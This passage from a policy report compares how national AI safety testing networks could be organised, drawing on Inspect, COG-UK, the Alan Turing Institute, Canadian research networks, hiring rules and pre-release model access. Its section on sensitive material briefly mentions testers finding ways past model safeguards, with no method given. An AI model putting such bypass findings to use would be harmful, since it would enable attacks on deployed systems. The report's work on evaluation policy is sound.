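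According to AISI's *Inspect* documentation, people can also add new testing and scoring methods through separate software packages. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations. Much of this work is pooled, because someone can add a test of chemistry knowledge without consulting whoever wrote the coding test.

There is good evidence that others find Inspect useful. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months. It said some of Inspect's features "would take us months to build ourselves", and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR built its own platform on top of Inspect and contributes to the code. AISI says other government institutions have adopted it too, but doesn't name them.

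These examples show that Inspect saves organisations from building the same thing twice, which is one part of coordination cost. They are weaker evidence that it helps separate centres work together on one test, because Apollo and METR mostly use it for their own work.

On 18 June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the system that an evaluator needs. It has five layers:

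- Evaluate, the framework for writing and scoring tests;
- Isolate, which contains the code that models run;
- Connect, which manages and records calls to the companies that provide models;
- Run, the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with;
- Scale, which hosts the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

AISI wants other organisations to use the Playbook to build their own versions of its institute, and presented it to the international network in Seoul soon after the release. AISI's announcement lists users of Inspect, its testing software, but no organisation that has adopted the Playbook, so there is evidence of demand for the software but not yet for the whole system.

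The Playbook could spare a country building a network months of argument about which systems to use. It might help most with isolation and record-keeping, because one centre's weakness in either could endanger the others. But each centre would still need enough engineers to run five layers of infrastructure. A small centre might do better to use only Inspect and let a larger one handle the rest.

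Two centres with the same software can also get different results if they give the model different amounts of computing power or mark the same answer differently. The international network's first guidance document, completed around the time of the Seoul meeting, therefore covers the settings for running a model and the criteria for scoring it. Centres that agree on these in advance can compare their results without a long discussion.

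The people who write a test and those who run it will still need to talk when a result makes no sense. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, because the testers gave it too little time, or because the task has no solution. Inspect will run a task even if it is faulty. The centre that runs a test therefore needs a quick way to reach the person who wrote it, and should preferably be allowed to stop the run without waiting for an answer.

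## How earlier public research networks performed

The studies of multi-university projects compare hundreds of fairly small collaborations. A national network also has a governing board, a budget that ministers can cut and partners who may outlast several governments, so this section also looks at a few whole networks. COG-UK sequenced coronavirus genomes in Britain during the pandemic. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, began as a partnership of universities. Canada's Networks of Centres of Excellence funded research networks in many subjects from 1989. They differed in who held the money, who could direct the nodes, and how they ended or changed.

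### COG-UK: many laboratories, one database

Comparing the full genetic sequences, or genomes, of viruses from many patients shows which variants are spreading and where. British scientists set up the COVID-19 Genomics UK consortium (COG-UK) in March 2020. On 1 April it received about £20 million from two public funders of medical research and the Wellcome Sanger Institute, one of the largest sequencing centres in the world. The government provided another £16.6 million in 2021.

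*COVID-19 Genomics UK (COG-UK) Consortium* (Marjanovic, Romanelli and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the network's work up to July 2021. COG-UK brought together 16 academic institutions, the four public health agencies of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, four large testing laboratories, the Sanger Institute and 79 hospital trusts or other bodies. Seventeen sites did the sequencing. COG-UK was not a legal entity, and its members kept a lot of freedom.

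The sites divided the work by urgency, as Nicholls, Poplawski and colleagues (2021) explain in *CLIMB-COVID*. Samples from hospitals and public health agencies generally went to a nearby laboratory, which could produce a genome within 24 to 48 hours of collection. Samples from mass testing were less urgent and generally went to the Sanger Institute, which could sequence far more at once.

A genome then passed through these steps:

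1. The site sequenced the sample with whatever method it preferred.
2. It uploaded the genome and some basic facts about the sample to CLIMB, a computing facility that microbiologists at many universities already used.
3. Central software checked the new genomes every day and merged them into one dataset.
4. Other programs used the dataset to work out how the virus was evolving, and sent the genomes to public databases.

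Sites could join more easily because they were free to choose their own methods and use the equipment and skills they already had. But different methods introduced different kinds of errors into the genomes, which made the central check essential. The hub required only four facts about each sample: an identifier, a date, the country within the UK and whether the sample came from random surveillance or an outbreak investigation. Researchers would have liked more, but a longer form would have burdened the laboratories more.

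COG-UK's hub had little say over how a site worked, but it authorised payment only after the site had uploaded its data.

| Measure | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Samples the sites could sequence per week | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Average time from taking a sample to uploading its data | 20 days (April 2020) | 6 days (June 2021) |
| Average cost per sample, without labour or overheads | £56 | £40 |

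By the end of 2020 COG-UK had produced 49 per cent of all coronavirus genomes sequenced worldwide, according to *A phylogenetics and variant calling pipeline to support SARS-CoV-2 genomic epidemiology*. By the end of July 2021 it had sequenced more than 800,000 genomes. Its results informed British decisions on travel, lockdowns and hospital outbreaks.

The six-day average is much longer than the 24 to 48 hours a local laboratory could achieve. But it covers every site and includes the bulk work, so it can't show whether local or central sequencing was faster for similar samples. Transport, missing information and queues could all have added days.

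Marjanovic and colleagues attribute COG-UK's speed partly to early funding, existing computers, people who already knew each other and a great deal of goodwill. They also credit leadership both at the centre and at the sites, and do not conclude that either central or local sequencing was better. Some members disagreed about this, and a few felt that some public health agencies had more influence than others over which samples to sequence. The evaluation also describes how COG-UK's loose structure slowed some contracts and policies, because it had no legal identity and, at first, too few administrators.

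COG-UK relied heavily on goodwill. Its £36.6 million comes to less than £46 per genome it produced in this period. Sequencing cost between £40 and £56 per sample, excluding salaries, so the members or other funders must have paid for much of the labour. Many people worked at an exhausting pace without direct funding from the consortium. Marjanovic and colleagues doubted that these people could have kept this up for long.

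COG-UK commissioned the evaluation and supplied most of the figures, which nobody audited. There was also no comparison group, and a single large laboratory might also have become faster and cheaper with 16 months of practice.

In spring 2021 COG-UK began handing routine sequencing over to the public health agencies, while universities stayed available for surges. This made sense, because permanent staff are better placed to do a routine job for years. But it was hard on researchers who had paused their careers for COG-UK and depended on its funding. Some of the network's machines and trained staff remained useful, and according to the evaluation, preserving these is more important than preserving the network itself.

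### The Alan Turing Institute: partners with a veto

Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding agency, founded the Alan Turing Institute in 2015. It covered only data science until the government added AI in 2017, and more universities joined in 2018. The Turing has its own staff and headquarters, but it also relied on researchers who held posts at its partner universities.

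In EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), an independent panel found that the founding agreement gave each board member a veto and involved the board in operational decisions, which sometimes made decisions slow and difficult. The founding universities kept their special position even though they no longer contributed core funding. The Turing's partners could block the centre, a different arrangement from COG-UK, where the hub could withhold money from the sites.

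The panel had no complaint about the general quality of the research. The Turing had worked on several hundred projects in five years. One project produced an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials, and another forecast Arctic sea ice six months ahead using far less computing power than older methods. A dozen government departments had used the Turing's guidance on AI ethics. The panel also admired the Turing's team of research engineers, which it thought no university and few companies could match.

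The Alan Turing Institute's problems were mostly with its role as a national institute. Some academics told the panel that it competed with universities for grants and did work that a single university could have done. Foreign and industrial partners were happier, and several called it a "one-stop shop" for reaching British academics. Some parts of government trusted its advice, but others said it couldn't always respond as quickly as they needed.

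The panel also struggled to work out how the institute had used its core funding, about £15 million a year from EPSRC. Auditors gave only "limited assurance", partly because staff had not completed timesheets consistently. EPSRC deserves some of the blame for the Turing's difficulties, because it had recently been giving out the core funding one year at a time, which made it risky to start long projects.

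The panel recommended at least another five years of core funding if the Turing adopted a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a financial plan. It also advised funders not to use the founding model again without understanding its implications. By March 2024 the Turing had rewritten its constitution, and that year the government announced a further £100 million for it.

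Britain already had the Alan Turing Institute when it decided in 2023 to build a new team for testing frontier models. The panel's report helps explain that choice, because a minister who wanted results within months would have hesitated to go through a board on which many members could veto decisions. The report also listed the new AI Safety Institute among the bodies whose relationship with the Turing had not been agreed.

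In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's board asking for a shift to national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. An UnHerd (2025) opinion piece pointed out that ministers had no direct power over the Turing and did not choose its chair or chief executive. But its main funder was a public agency, and the institute agreed to much of the request. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK govs defence security and sovereignty AI* reported that it planned to close, complete or spin out a "significant" number of projects. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* reported that it still planned to continue some work on health and the environment. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down.

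The institute was slow to change direction after the letter. In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, published the results of another independent review. The *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported clear scientific excellence but judged the Turing's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted the Turing to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, to bring back external scientific advice, and to agree with EPSRC on how to measure value for money.

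George Williamson has since become chief executive. In October he argued that Britain needs its own AI because other countries could cut off the systems it depends on (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). At the end of November, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress". The Turing has therefore survived calls to wind it down, but with a narrower purpose and a weaker claim to represent all of British AI research.

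The vetoes can't explain all of this, because the Turing had already reformed its constitution when the 2026 reviewers found its direction and value for money unsatisfactory. It had been trying to serve universities, companies, charities and several parts of government, which wanted different things. In 2024 the panel supported a strategy built around defence, the environment and health, but the 2026 reviewers wanted one mission. A single institute with the same broad remit and the same changing official advice might also have disappointed people.

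### Canada's Networks of Centres of Excellence

The Canadian programme gave its researchers more freedom and lasted much longer. The federal government launched it in 1989 to use research talent from universities, companies and the public sector to improve the economy and quality of life, according to Performance Management Network's *Review of Relevance and Effectiveness of the NCE Program* (2013). It funded many networks, each with its own subject.

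KPMG Consulting's *NCE Evaluation Final Report* describes a programme run by the federal industry department and the three national research councils, which chose the networks by competition. Each network had a board that divided its grant among researchers, who stayed at their own universities. The board could refuse to fund a project but couldn't instruct a professor to work on something else.

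Research Money's *Networks of Centres of Excellence program looking ahead* reported that the programme had 22 networks and C$77.4 million a year after the 1999 federal budget greatly increased its funding. Each network received about C$3.5 million on average, shared among researchers at many universities. This could pay for joint projects, students and meetings, but hardly for a large central laboratory. The programme later added centres for turning research into products and networks led by businesses.

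Some networks continued after their grants ended. Mitacs began in 1999 as a network for mathematics and is now a separate organisation that funds research internships across Canada. The Stem Cell Network later received federal money directly. These are good results for a programme meant to build lasting links, but they provide little evidence about how quickly such a network could respond to an emergency.

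Consultants evaluated the programme at least five times between 1997 and 2015. The programme's managers read the 2013 findings as broadly favourable to the model. Networks of Centres of Excellence's *Management Response to the 2013 Review of Relevance and Effectiveness* (2013) said the findings supported federal funding because it enhanced the scope and nature of the work. The managers had an obvious interest in that reading. Even a fair and favourable review would not have shown whether the same money could do more elsewhere.

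A single decision ended the programme after almost thirty years and several evaluations. In December 2018 the government announced that it would wind the programme down and gradually move its money to the New Frontiers in Research Fund, which supports international, interdisciplinary and high-risk research. Existing networks could finish their current awards, and researchers kept their university jobs, but there would be no new networks.

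### What the three networks had in common

| Question | COG-UK | Alan Turing Institute | Networks of Centres of Excellence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the money? | Medical research funders and the health department | Mainly EPSRC, with money from companies, charities and defence | The industry department and three research councils |
| Who could direct the nodes? | Nobody fully, but the hub paid only for uploaded data | Nobody; board members could block the centre | Each network's board, through grants |
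| What did it produce? | More than 800,000 genomes by July 2021 | Hundreds of varied projects | Research, training and lasting links in many subjects |
| What did evaluators find? | Fast and useful, but too dependent on goodwill | Good research, unclear role, slow decisions | Support for federal funding of the model in 2013 |
| How did it end or change? | Routine work went to health agencies | Ministers pushed it towards defence and security | The government moved the money to another fund |

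These histories weaken one argument for networks, that governments find them harder to redirect or close than a single institute. Having separate employers gave researchers some protection, but all three networks depended heavily on public money, and the people who controlled that money could end or reshape the joint work. The Turing did change direction more slowly than the American AI institute, which stopped publishing when officials told it to. To be independent, a network therefore needs several sources of money as well as several employers.

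These cases suggest, but don't prove, that networks succeed when they have an urgent task, a standard product and a strong hub. COG-UK had all three. Its members wanted to track the same virus, genomes from different sites were comparable, and CLIMB gave everyone the same place to send them. By contrast, the Turing's work ranged from ethics guidance to ice forecasts, and its partners could overrule its centre. The Canadian networks were designed to cover many subjects.

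Three cases can't prove this. COG-UK also had early money, an existing computing facility and hundreds of willing volunteers, and three networks are too few to separate the effects of so many possible causes. The measures of success also differ, and counting genomes is much easier than judging whether an ethics guide was worth its cost. Any choice of cases can also mislead, since people study networks like COG-UK partly because they did well and may never evaluate a consortium that collapsed after six months.

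GenomeTrakr, a US Food and Drug Administration network, connects laboratories that sequence bacteria from food. It had sequenced nearly 500,000 samples since 2013, according to Nicholls and colleagues. It did this without the urgency of a pandemic, so a network with a standard product doesn't need a national emergency to be productive. Urgency probably explains why COG-UK's members worked so hard for so little money, and why they could not keep doing so.

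The Spanish region of Andalusia, with 8.5 million people, built a network in which hospitals sequence coronavirus samples and send the data to a central platform. *A Genomic Surveillance Circuit for Emerging Viral Pathogens* attributes the network's consistent results to a common sequencing method and analysis. COG-UK, however, managed with many sequencing methods. Both networks handled results centrally, which suggests that a hub can let laboratories choose their methods if it can check what they send. But both sequenced the same virus, so they can't show that the arrangement would work for other kinds of research.

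The details of how COG-UK worked are better evidence than the comparison of three totals because their effects are easy to explain. A site has a reason to upload its data promptly if it would otherwise go unpaid, and a short form is likely to get more complete answers than a long one. A board on which every member has a veto will tend to be slow in any field. A government could use these lessons without believing that three features guarantee success.

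These networks also show that a hub can be strong without being large or employing most of the staff. COG-UK's hub was strong because it controlled payment and the only shared dataset. The Turing's centre had staff, a building and a famous name, but it needed every partner's consent for some decisions.

### How far AI evaluation resembles sequencing

AI evaluation is somewhat like COG-UK's work, in that new models keep appearing, results lose value as they age, and a minister needs a single summary of many tests. Some tests are also more urgent than others. A shared format such as Inspect's could do for test results roughly what CLIMB did for genomes.

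AI safety evaluation most resembles the work of these earlier networks when several centres run established tests on open-weight models. Each centre can run its share of the tests and send the results to a hub. The hub could ask for the model's version and the test settings, and pay each centre when its results arrive.

But methods for testing AI are much less settled than methods for sequencing. Two laboratories that sequence the same sample well should get nearly the same genome, whatever machines they use, while two careful AI tests can disagree because their settings differ. COG-UK could let its sites choose their methods because it could check the genomes they produced, for example by using central software to flag those with too many gaps. Software can't easily spot a faulty AI task, so an AI network that gave its sites the same freedom would need to collect full records of its tests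 and have experts read the surprising ones. That would be slower and more expensive than an automatic nightly check.

Unreleased AI models also belong to companies, so a testing centre needs a company's permission to use them. COG-UK's samples came from hospitals and testing centres that were part of the public effort against the virus, and adding a laboratory increased the number of samples it could sequence. Adding a fourth AI testing centre does not increase capacity if the company allows only one centre to use its model.

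COG-UK and an AI testing network also differ in how much they need to keep secret. COG-UK sorted its data into three levels: public, open to members, and restricted. Members needed a specific agreement to exchange restricted data, such as the identifiers that could link a sample to a patient's records. An AI network could use similar levels. But COG-UK wanted to publish its main product, the genomes, and most of their value came from wide sharing. A tester, by contrast, should not send 17 sites a working method for getting past an AI model's safeguards.

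AI testing also has no obvious end, because governments will have to test new models for as long as companies release them. COG-UK could rely on goodwill because people expected the emergency to pass, and it then gave the routine work to permanent agencies. A university may gladly lend two engineers for a crisis, but by the third year it will want them back or ask someone to pay their salaries.

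## Talent: clusters, pay and the movement of researchers

Universities want their engineers back because few people can do this work, and companies and governments are trying to hire them too. People who favour a single institute often conflate two claims, that researchers do better work near other good researchers and that a strong institute recruits more easily. Studies of scientists and inventors only weakly support the first claim, while the evidence for the second is better.

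### Do researchers do better work near each other?

The best-known evidence on clusters is Moretti (2021), *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, which used patents filed in the United States between 1971 and 2007 to follow 109,846 inventors. It found that inventors produced more and better patents after moving to a city with many others in their field. Doubling the size of a cluster was associated with about 5 per cent more patents per inventor.

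Bigger clusters may not be the cause, though. Promising inventors may choose large clusters, or a local subsidy may both attract inventors and pay for their patents. Moretti ran two tests to rule out such explanations, but Wiebe (2026), in a comment on the paper, found serious mistakes in both. One test compared inventors before and after a move, but its formula left out how much the move changed the size of their cluster. The other used the number of inventors in other cities to predict each cluster's growth. The data were not sorted by city, so the program subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of comparing the same city over time. After Wiebe corrected the mistakes, neither test showed a clear effect. The *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's paper, published the comment in July 2026.

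Wiebe acknowledges that errors in recording who moved could be hiding a real effect. But according to Wiebe's post *Moretti replication published in AER*, patent quality, measured by citations, also falls as clusters grow. Large companies in big clusters may simply file more patents for use in lawsuits.

Even Moretti's original figure would be a modest reason to merge centres. Moretti also counts a whole city as one cluster, so two rival institutes in London would already belong to the same cluster.

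Sudden deaths provide a cleaner test because researchers do not choose them. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) compared the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly with similar coauthors of scientists who lived. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Output fell no more among coauthors at the dead scientist's institution than among those elsewhere, but it fell by 12.2 per cent among those whose topics were closest to the dead scientist's. The comparison by institution is less certain than the others because a university may have compensated the colleagues who remained.

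In Nazi Germany, whole groups of colleagues disappeared at once. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, shows how unevenly this fell: Heidelberg lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians but not one physicist. If nearness matters a great deal, the mathematicians who stayed should have done worse work than the physicists. In another study from 2012, Waldinger found no loss of output among professors whose departments had lost colleagues, as Borjas and Doran (2015) report in *Which Peers Matter?*

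### Colleagues and collaborators

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies covered different relationships. The professors Waldinger studied had shared a department, while everyone in the study of deaths had written papers with the scientist who died. A distant collaborator may matter more than a colleague in the same department who works on something else. The period may also matter, since scientists worked in teams much less often in the 1930s.

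Borjas and Doran separated these relationships in a single case. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated. Borjas and Doran asked what happened to those who stayed when they lost people from their department, their field or their list of coauthors:

- Losing people from the same department had no consistent effect.
- When emigration from a field rose by 10 percentage points, those who stayed published about 7 per cent more, probably because they faced less competition for jobs and journal space.
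- Losing an average coauthor made no consistent difference either, but the 5 per cent of authors with the best coauthors published 8 per cent less for every tenth of their coauthors who left.

This suggests that good people at an AI safety institute help each other mainly when they work on the same project. Putting a biologist and a cyber tester in adjacent offices does little by itself, and a network can get much of the benefit if its centres run real joint projects. However, all this evidence concerns patents and papers, and testers with an unreleased model may not be free to discuss it outside the building the way mathematicians can share a draft.

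### Do good people attract good people?

Waldinger's work on the dismissals supports the claim about recruiting, even though it undermines the one about nearness. A department that lost a tenth of its scientists soon produced about 0.2 standard deviations less, and its output was still lower in 1980, whereas departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs had recovered by 1961. If the remaining professors worked as well as before, something else must explain a decline that lasted almost fifty years. Waldinger found that an important part of the explanation was that the departments hired weaker scientists afterwards, especially if they had lost their best ones.

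*How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) followed 140 departments of evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008. After a star arrived, the average quality of later recruits rose by 64 per cent. The scientists already there became no more productive overall. Those working in areas related to the star's became more productive, but those in unrelated areas became less so, perhaps because the star's subject took money and posts from theirs.

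Agrawal and colleagues are cautious about calling this causal, because stars may prefer departments that are already improving. If the effect is real, a new institute should gain more from it than a famous one, since the rise in recruits' quality was largest outside the top-ranked departments. That supports Bitkom's advice that Germany find a technical director with an international reputation before recruiting anyone else.

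A department that recruits better people mostly takes them from other departments. A government therefore gains little if a star researcher at its institute attracts staff from its own cybersecurity agency, but it does gain if they come from companies or from abroad. In a network whose centres hire separately, one centre may likewise fill its posts by taking staff from another.

### How Britain hires

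Hiring quickly was one of the British institute's first difficulties. AI specialists are used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates hiring in the British civil service, which must normally hold a fair and open competition for each job, though the law allows exceptions when the needs of the service justify them.

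In 2024 the institute and the commission devised a "class approval", which covers a type of job instead of one named person. The institute could hire a small number of people this way if it put them through technical and behavioural interviews. The commission watched how the institute used the approvals, then allowed it more. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. Class approvals let a public body hire faster without a new legal form, and the commission has since offered them to other organisations.

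The AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work and can sponsor visas, according to its *Careers* page. Security checks are more restrictive, with the middle levels usually requiring at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requiring ten. An engineer who arrives from California can therefore start on some projects long before being cleared for others.

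The founders' reputation also helped. Bitkom writes that Britain assembled a team of leading researchers in the first eleven weeks, and that the prime minister personally helped recruit the first of them. The institute now tells applicants that they will have early access to models from several companies, plenty of computing power and chances to publish. No single AI company can offer access to its rivals' unreleased models. If only the hub of a network has that access, the outlying centres can't offer it either and would have to recruit on other grounds.

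Some of the people who built that reputation have moved on. The institute's website lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. In June 2026 the civil service advertised for a director and a chief research officer. These changes in leadership don't show how long other researchers stay, but jobs filled by exception are for a fixed period, so some turnover is by design. Turnover can also have benefits, since a researcher who returns to a university can teach students how to test models. The evidence on star researchers suggests that the institute should worry most about losing people whom others came to work with.

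Rules on the jobs officials can take after leaving government can also affect who joins. On 17 November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of the rules that apply to senior officials. A researcher who expects to return to industry in two years will want to know about these rules before accepting a post.

### What public institutes pay

AISI's technical staff are paid a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". One research post at the institute was advertised as outside the government's pay framework for digital jobs. The employer also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base salary, but contributes nothing on the allowance. A hypothetical employee with a £60,000 salary and a £60,000 allowance would therefore receive a contribution of about £17,400, or 14.5 per cent of total pay.

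Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* gives an example of normal senior pay, for a post in charge of AI adoption across the civil service. Companies pay more than AISI does, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and often add shares, which a government can't offer.

The pay gap has probably grown. Pralle and colleagues cite the payroll company Rise, which reported that pay for AI safety specialists had risen by 45 per cent since 2023. A vendor's figure is weak evidence, but it illustrates how quickly a fixed allowance could go out of date. If the market rate rose by 45 per cent, an institute that paid 80 per cent of that rate in 2023 and then froze its pay would end up paying about 55 per cent of it.

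People still join, so pay is not all that matters to them. Bitkom expects mission, speed and technical quality to attract the best people to a German institute, but still wants it to be able to exceed the public pay scale. That seems right, because someone who would accept half of a company salary for interesting work may still refuse a quarter of it.

### Germany's rule against paying more

In Germany, a legal rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. A federally funded company is less bound by public-sector wage agreements, but it still needs an exemption from the rule to pay more.

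Parliament gave the innovation agency SPRIND such an exemption because an employer in a very competitive field has to negotiate quickly and make binding offers. If a ministry had to approve the salary first, the candidate could sign elsewhere before it replied.

Bitkom wants the same freedom for the AI institute. The strongest objection is that it would be unfair for a tester at the institute to earn far more than someone doing similar work at the BSI, the cybersecurity agency, as could then happen. If only a central company could pay more, it would also recruit from the BSI and from research centres such as DFKI and CISPA, which are supposed to be its partners. Germany would then end up with something close to a single institute, even if it had planned a network.

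A government that wants a lasting network should therefore either extend the exemption to the partner centres or let the central body top up the pay of partner staff while they work on its tests. Extending the exemption would cost more, and a finance ministry may well refuse to let five employers set their own pay.

### People who will not move

The best argument for a network is that some people won't join a single institute at any salary it could pay. A professor may want to keep a laboratory and students, and someone with a family in Leeds or Dresden may not want to live in the capital. A single institute can let staff work elsewhere, as AISI does in government offices in six other British cities, including Edinburgh and Cardiff. But a single institute can't so easily hire people who want to keep their university posts.

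Expertise may also be spreading across more departments. *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2013) found that the top fifth of departments in evolutionary biology produced about 75 per cent of the field's citation-weighted output in 1980 and about 60 per cent in 2000, while the share produced by the top fifth of individuals rose. If AI safety has developed in the same way, a government will find more of the people it wants outside the two or three best-known departments.

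Joint appointments suit such people and protect training. Borjas and Doran cite an earlier study by Waldinger, which found that doctoral students suffered after the Nazis drove out their supervisors, but the supervisors' fellow professors did not. A national institute that hires six professors full-time may get six good evaluators now but fewer new ones in five years. With joint posts, the professors could keep teaching and bring students into the work.

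The drawback of a network is that its centres compete for staff. If three centres each want a specialist in pathogens and the country has four, they will bid against each other and the public will pay more for the same four people. A single body could avoid this by making the offers and letting each new employee choose which centre to join.

### A country with thirty evaluators

Suppose a country has only thirty qualified people who would test models for the government, full-time or part-time. Eighteen would take a full-time job in the capital. The other twelve would stay at their universities and give two days a week, which adds up to 4.8 full-time posts. Suppose also that people who work across sites lose a quarter of their working time to coordination. All these figures are invented.

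| Arrangement | Full-time posts | After coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Single institute, full-time staff only | 18 | 18 |
| Three centres that share every test | 22.8 | 17.1 |
| One institute with twelve joint appointments | 22.8 | 21.6 |

The three centres hire all thirty people but get less done than the single institute with eighteen. They would do better only if coordination took less than about 21 per cent of everyone's time, which might be possible if each centre had its own subject. Groups of ten would also be small enough for the quality of the work to suffer.

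Joint appointments with one institute work best here because only the twelve part-time staff lose a quarter of their time. The other eighteen would spend some time working with them, but joint appointments remain the best option unless this takes more than a fifth of the eighteen's week. They also keep the twelve in teaching. If each of the twelve trained one future evaluator every four years, the country would gain three a year, a tenth of its present total.

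The scarcity of specialists strengthens the case against three full centres. If four of the thirty are biologists, at least one centre will have none, or only one, who may fall ill or leave for a company. A single institute could call on all four, even if two of them worked there only two days a week.

The result depends most on how many of the thirty people would move. If 27 would, joint appointments would add less than one full-time post, and the government might reasonably decide against them. If only nine would, a single institute would have nine full-time staff, and adding the other 21 for two days a week would bring it to the equivalent of 15.3 full-time posts. The institute would then depend on the universities for more than a third of its working time, and would have to give them some say in the timetable. A government can find out how many would move by asking the thirty people before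 it chooses a design.

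## Sensitive information: who can be trusted with models and findings

A government that has found enough good testers still has to decide what each of them may see, because they work with models the public doesn't have and some of their findings would help an attacker. How many institutions can safely hold this information depends on the kind of information. Secrecy seems to be the strongest argument for a single institute, since a secret seems easier to keep in one building than in ten.

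### Four kinds of sensitive material

| Material | Example | Who can restrict it | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and their weights | A model due for release next month | The developer and its home government | Let others run the model without safeguards |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, release dates | The developer, mostly by contract | Help competitors |
| Classified threat knowledge | What a hostile group still lacks to build a weapon | The government that classified it | Help attackers, expose sources |
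| Dangerous test results | A working way past a safeguard | Whoever ran the test, within any agreement with the developer | Let others repeat the attack |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Testers can do much of their work without a copy of the weights, by sending questions to a model that stays on the developer's machines. An institute could lose its access if a trade secret leaked, but the leak would mostly hurt the developer.

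Classified knowledge passes from the state to the testers. A biologist without clearance can check whether a model's answers about a pathogen are correct, but may not know which answer would solve a problem holding up a real weapons programme.

Dangerous test results are the hardest to control. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have let users develop biological weapons. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, all of them were fixed before the release. Such findings need to reach the developer quickly and almost no one else, and they become much less dangerous once the fix works. But a method for bypassing an open-weight model's safeguards stays dangerous because people already have copies of the model, and any laboratory that finds the method can publish it without permission.

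### How voluntary access works

Pre-deployment access broadly works like this:

1. The developer and the institute agree on what testers may see, what they must keep secret and what they may publish.
2. The developer gives them access to a version close to the final one, sometimes with filters switched off.
3. The testers report problems to the developer.
4. The developer decides whether to fix them, delay the release or go ahead anyway.

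A developer can refuse to give a government institute access to its models, and it can ignore what the institute finds. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that the British institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway.

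A developer may prefer to deal with few evaluators. Each one needs a legal agreement, a security check and engineers to answer its questions, often just before a release, when they are busiest. A leak is also harder to investigate with ten recipients than with one. CEPA also warns that companies could face overlapping tests with conflicting standards. Trust takes time to build, and hiring people from Google DeepMind and other AI companies helped the British institute earn developers' trust. Developers may also have a self-interested reason, since a company with one evaluator has only one critic to satisfy.

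A network can address most of these concerns by having one member sign the agreement and deal with the developer for the rest. The developer still has to trust that member to control what the others see.

### Who got to test Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected users. Britain's AI Security Institute was reportedly the only government body outside the United States among them. Within a week, the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

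Germany's BSI was also talking to Anthropic, but The Decoder reported that the talks had given it insight into how the model worked and no direct access to test it. The BSI is used to handling classified material, so a lack of secure rooms is unlikely to be the reason. Unlike Germany, Britain had an institute that had worked with developers for more than two years.

Access changed several times over the following months.

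| Date in 2026 | Model | Change in access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | The US government bars everyone who is not a US national |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | The US government allows release to trusted American organisations |
| 30 June | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | The US government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic releases it to approved American partners, without British tests |
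| September | Mythos 5 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, starts testing |
| 11 October | New models | Reports emerge that Washington has dropped its objection to early British tests |
| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 | Verified American public-sector security teams can use it |

The June ban covered even foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that ENISA lost its access, while some early users of the preview version, including Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but The Next Web noted that the agency still didn't have Mythos 5.1.

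A developer's dislike of dealing with many organisations explains little of this, because the organisations' nationality clearly mattered more than their number. Anthropic at first chose only one government body outside the United States. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to more than 100 companies and institutions inside the country in June. However, those organisations mostly wanted to defend their own systems, which requires less help from the developer than a full safety evaluation.

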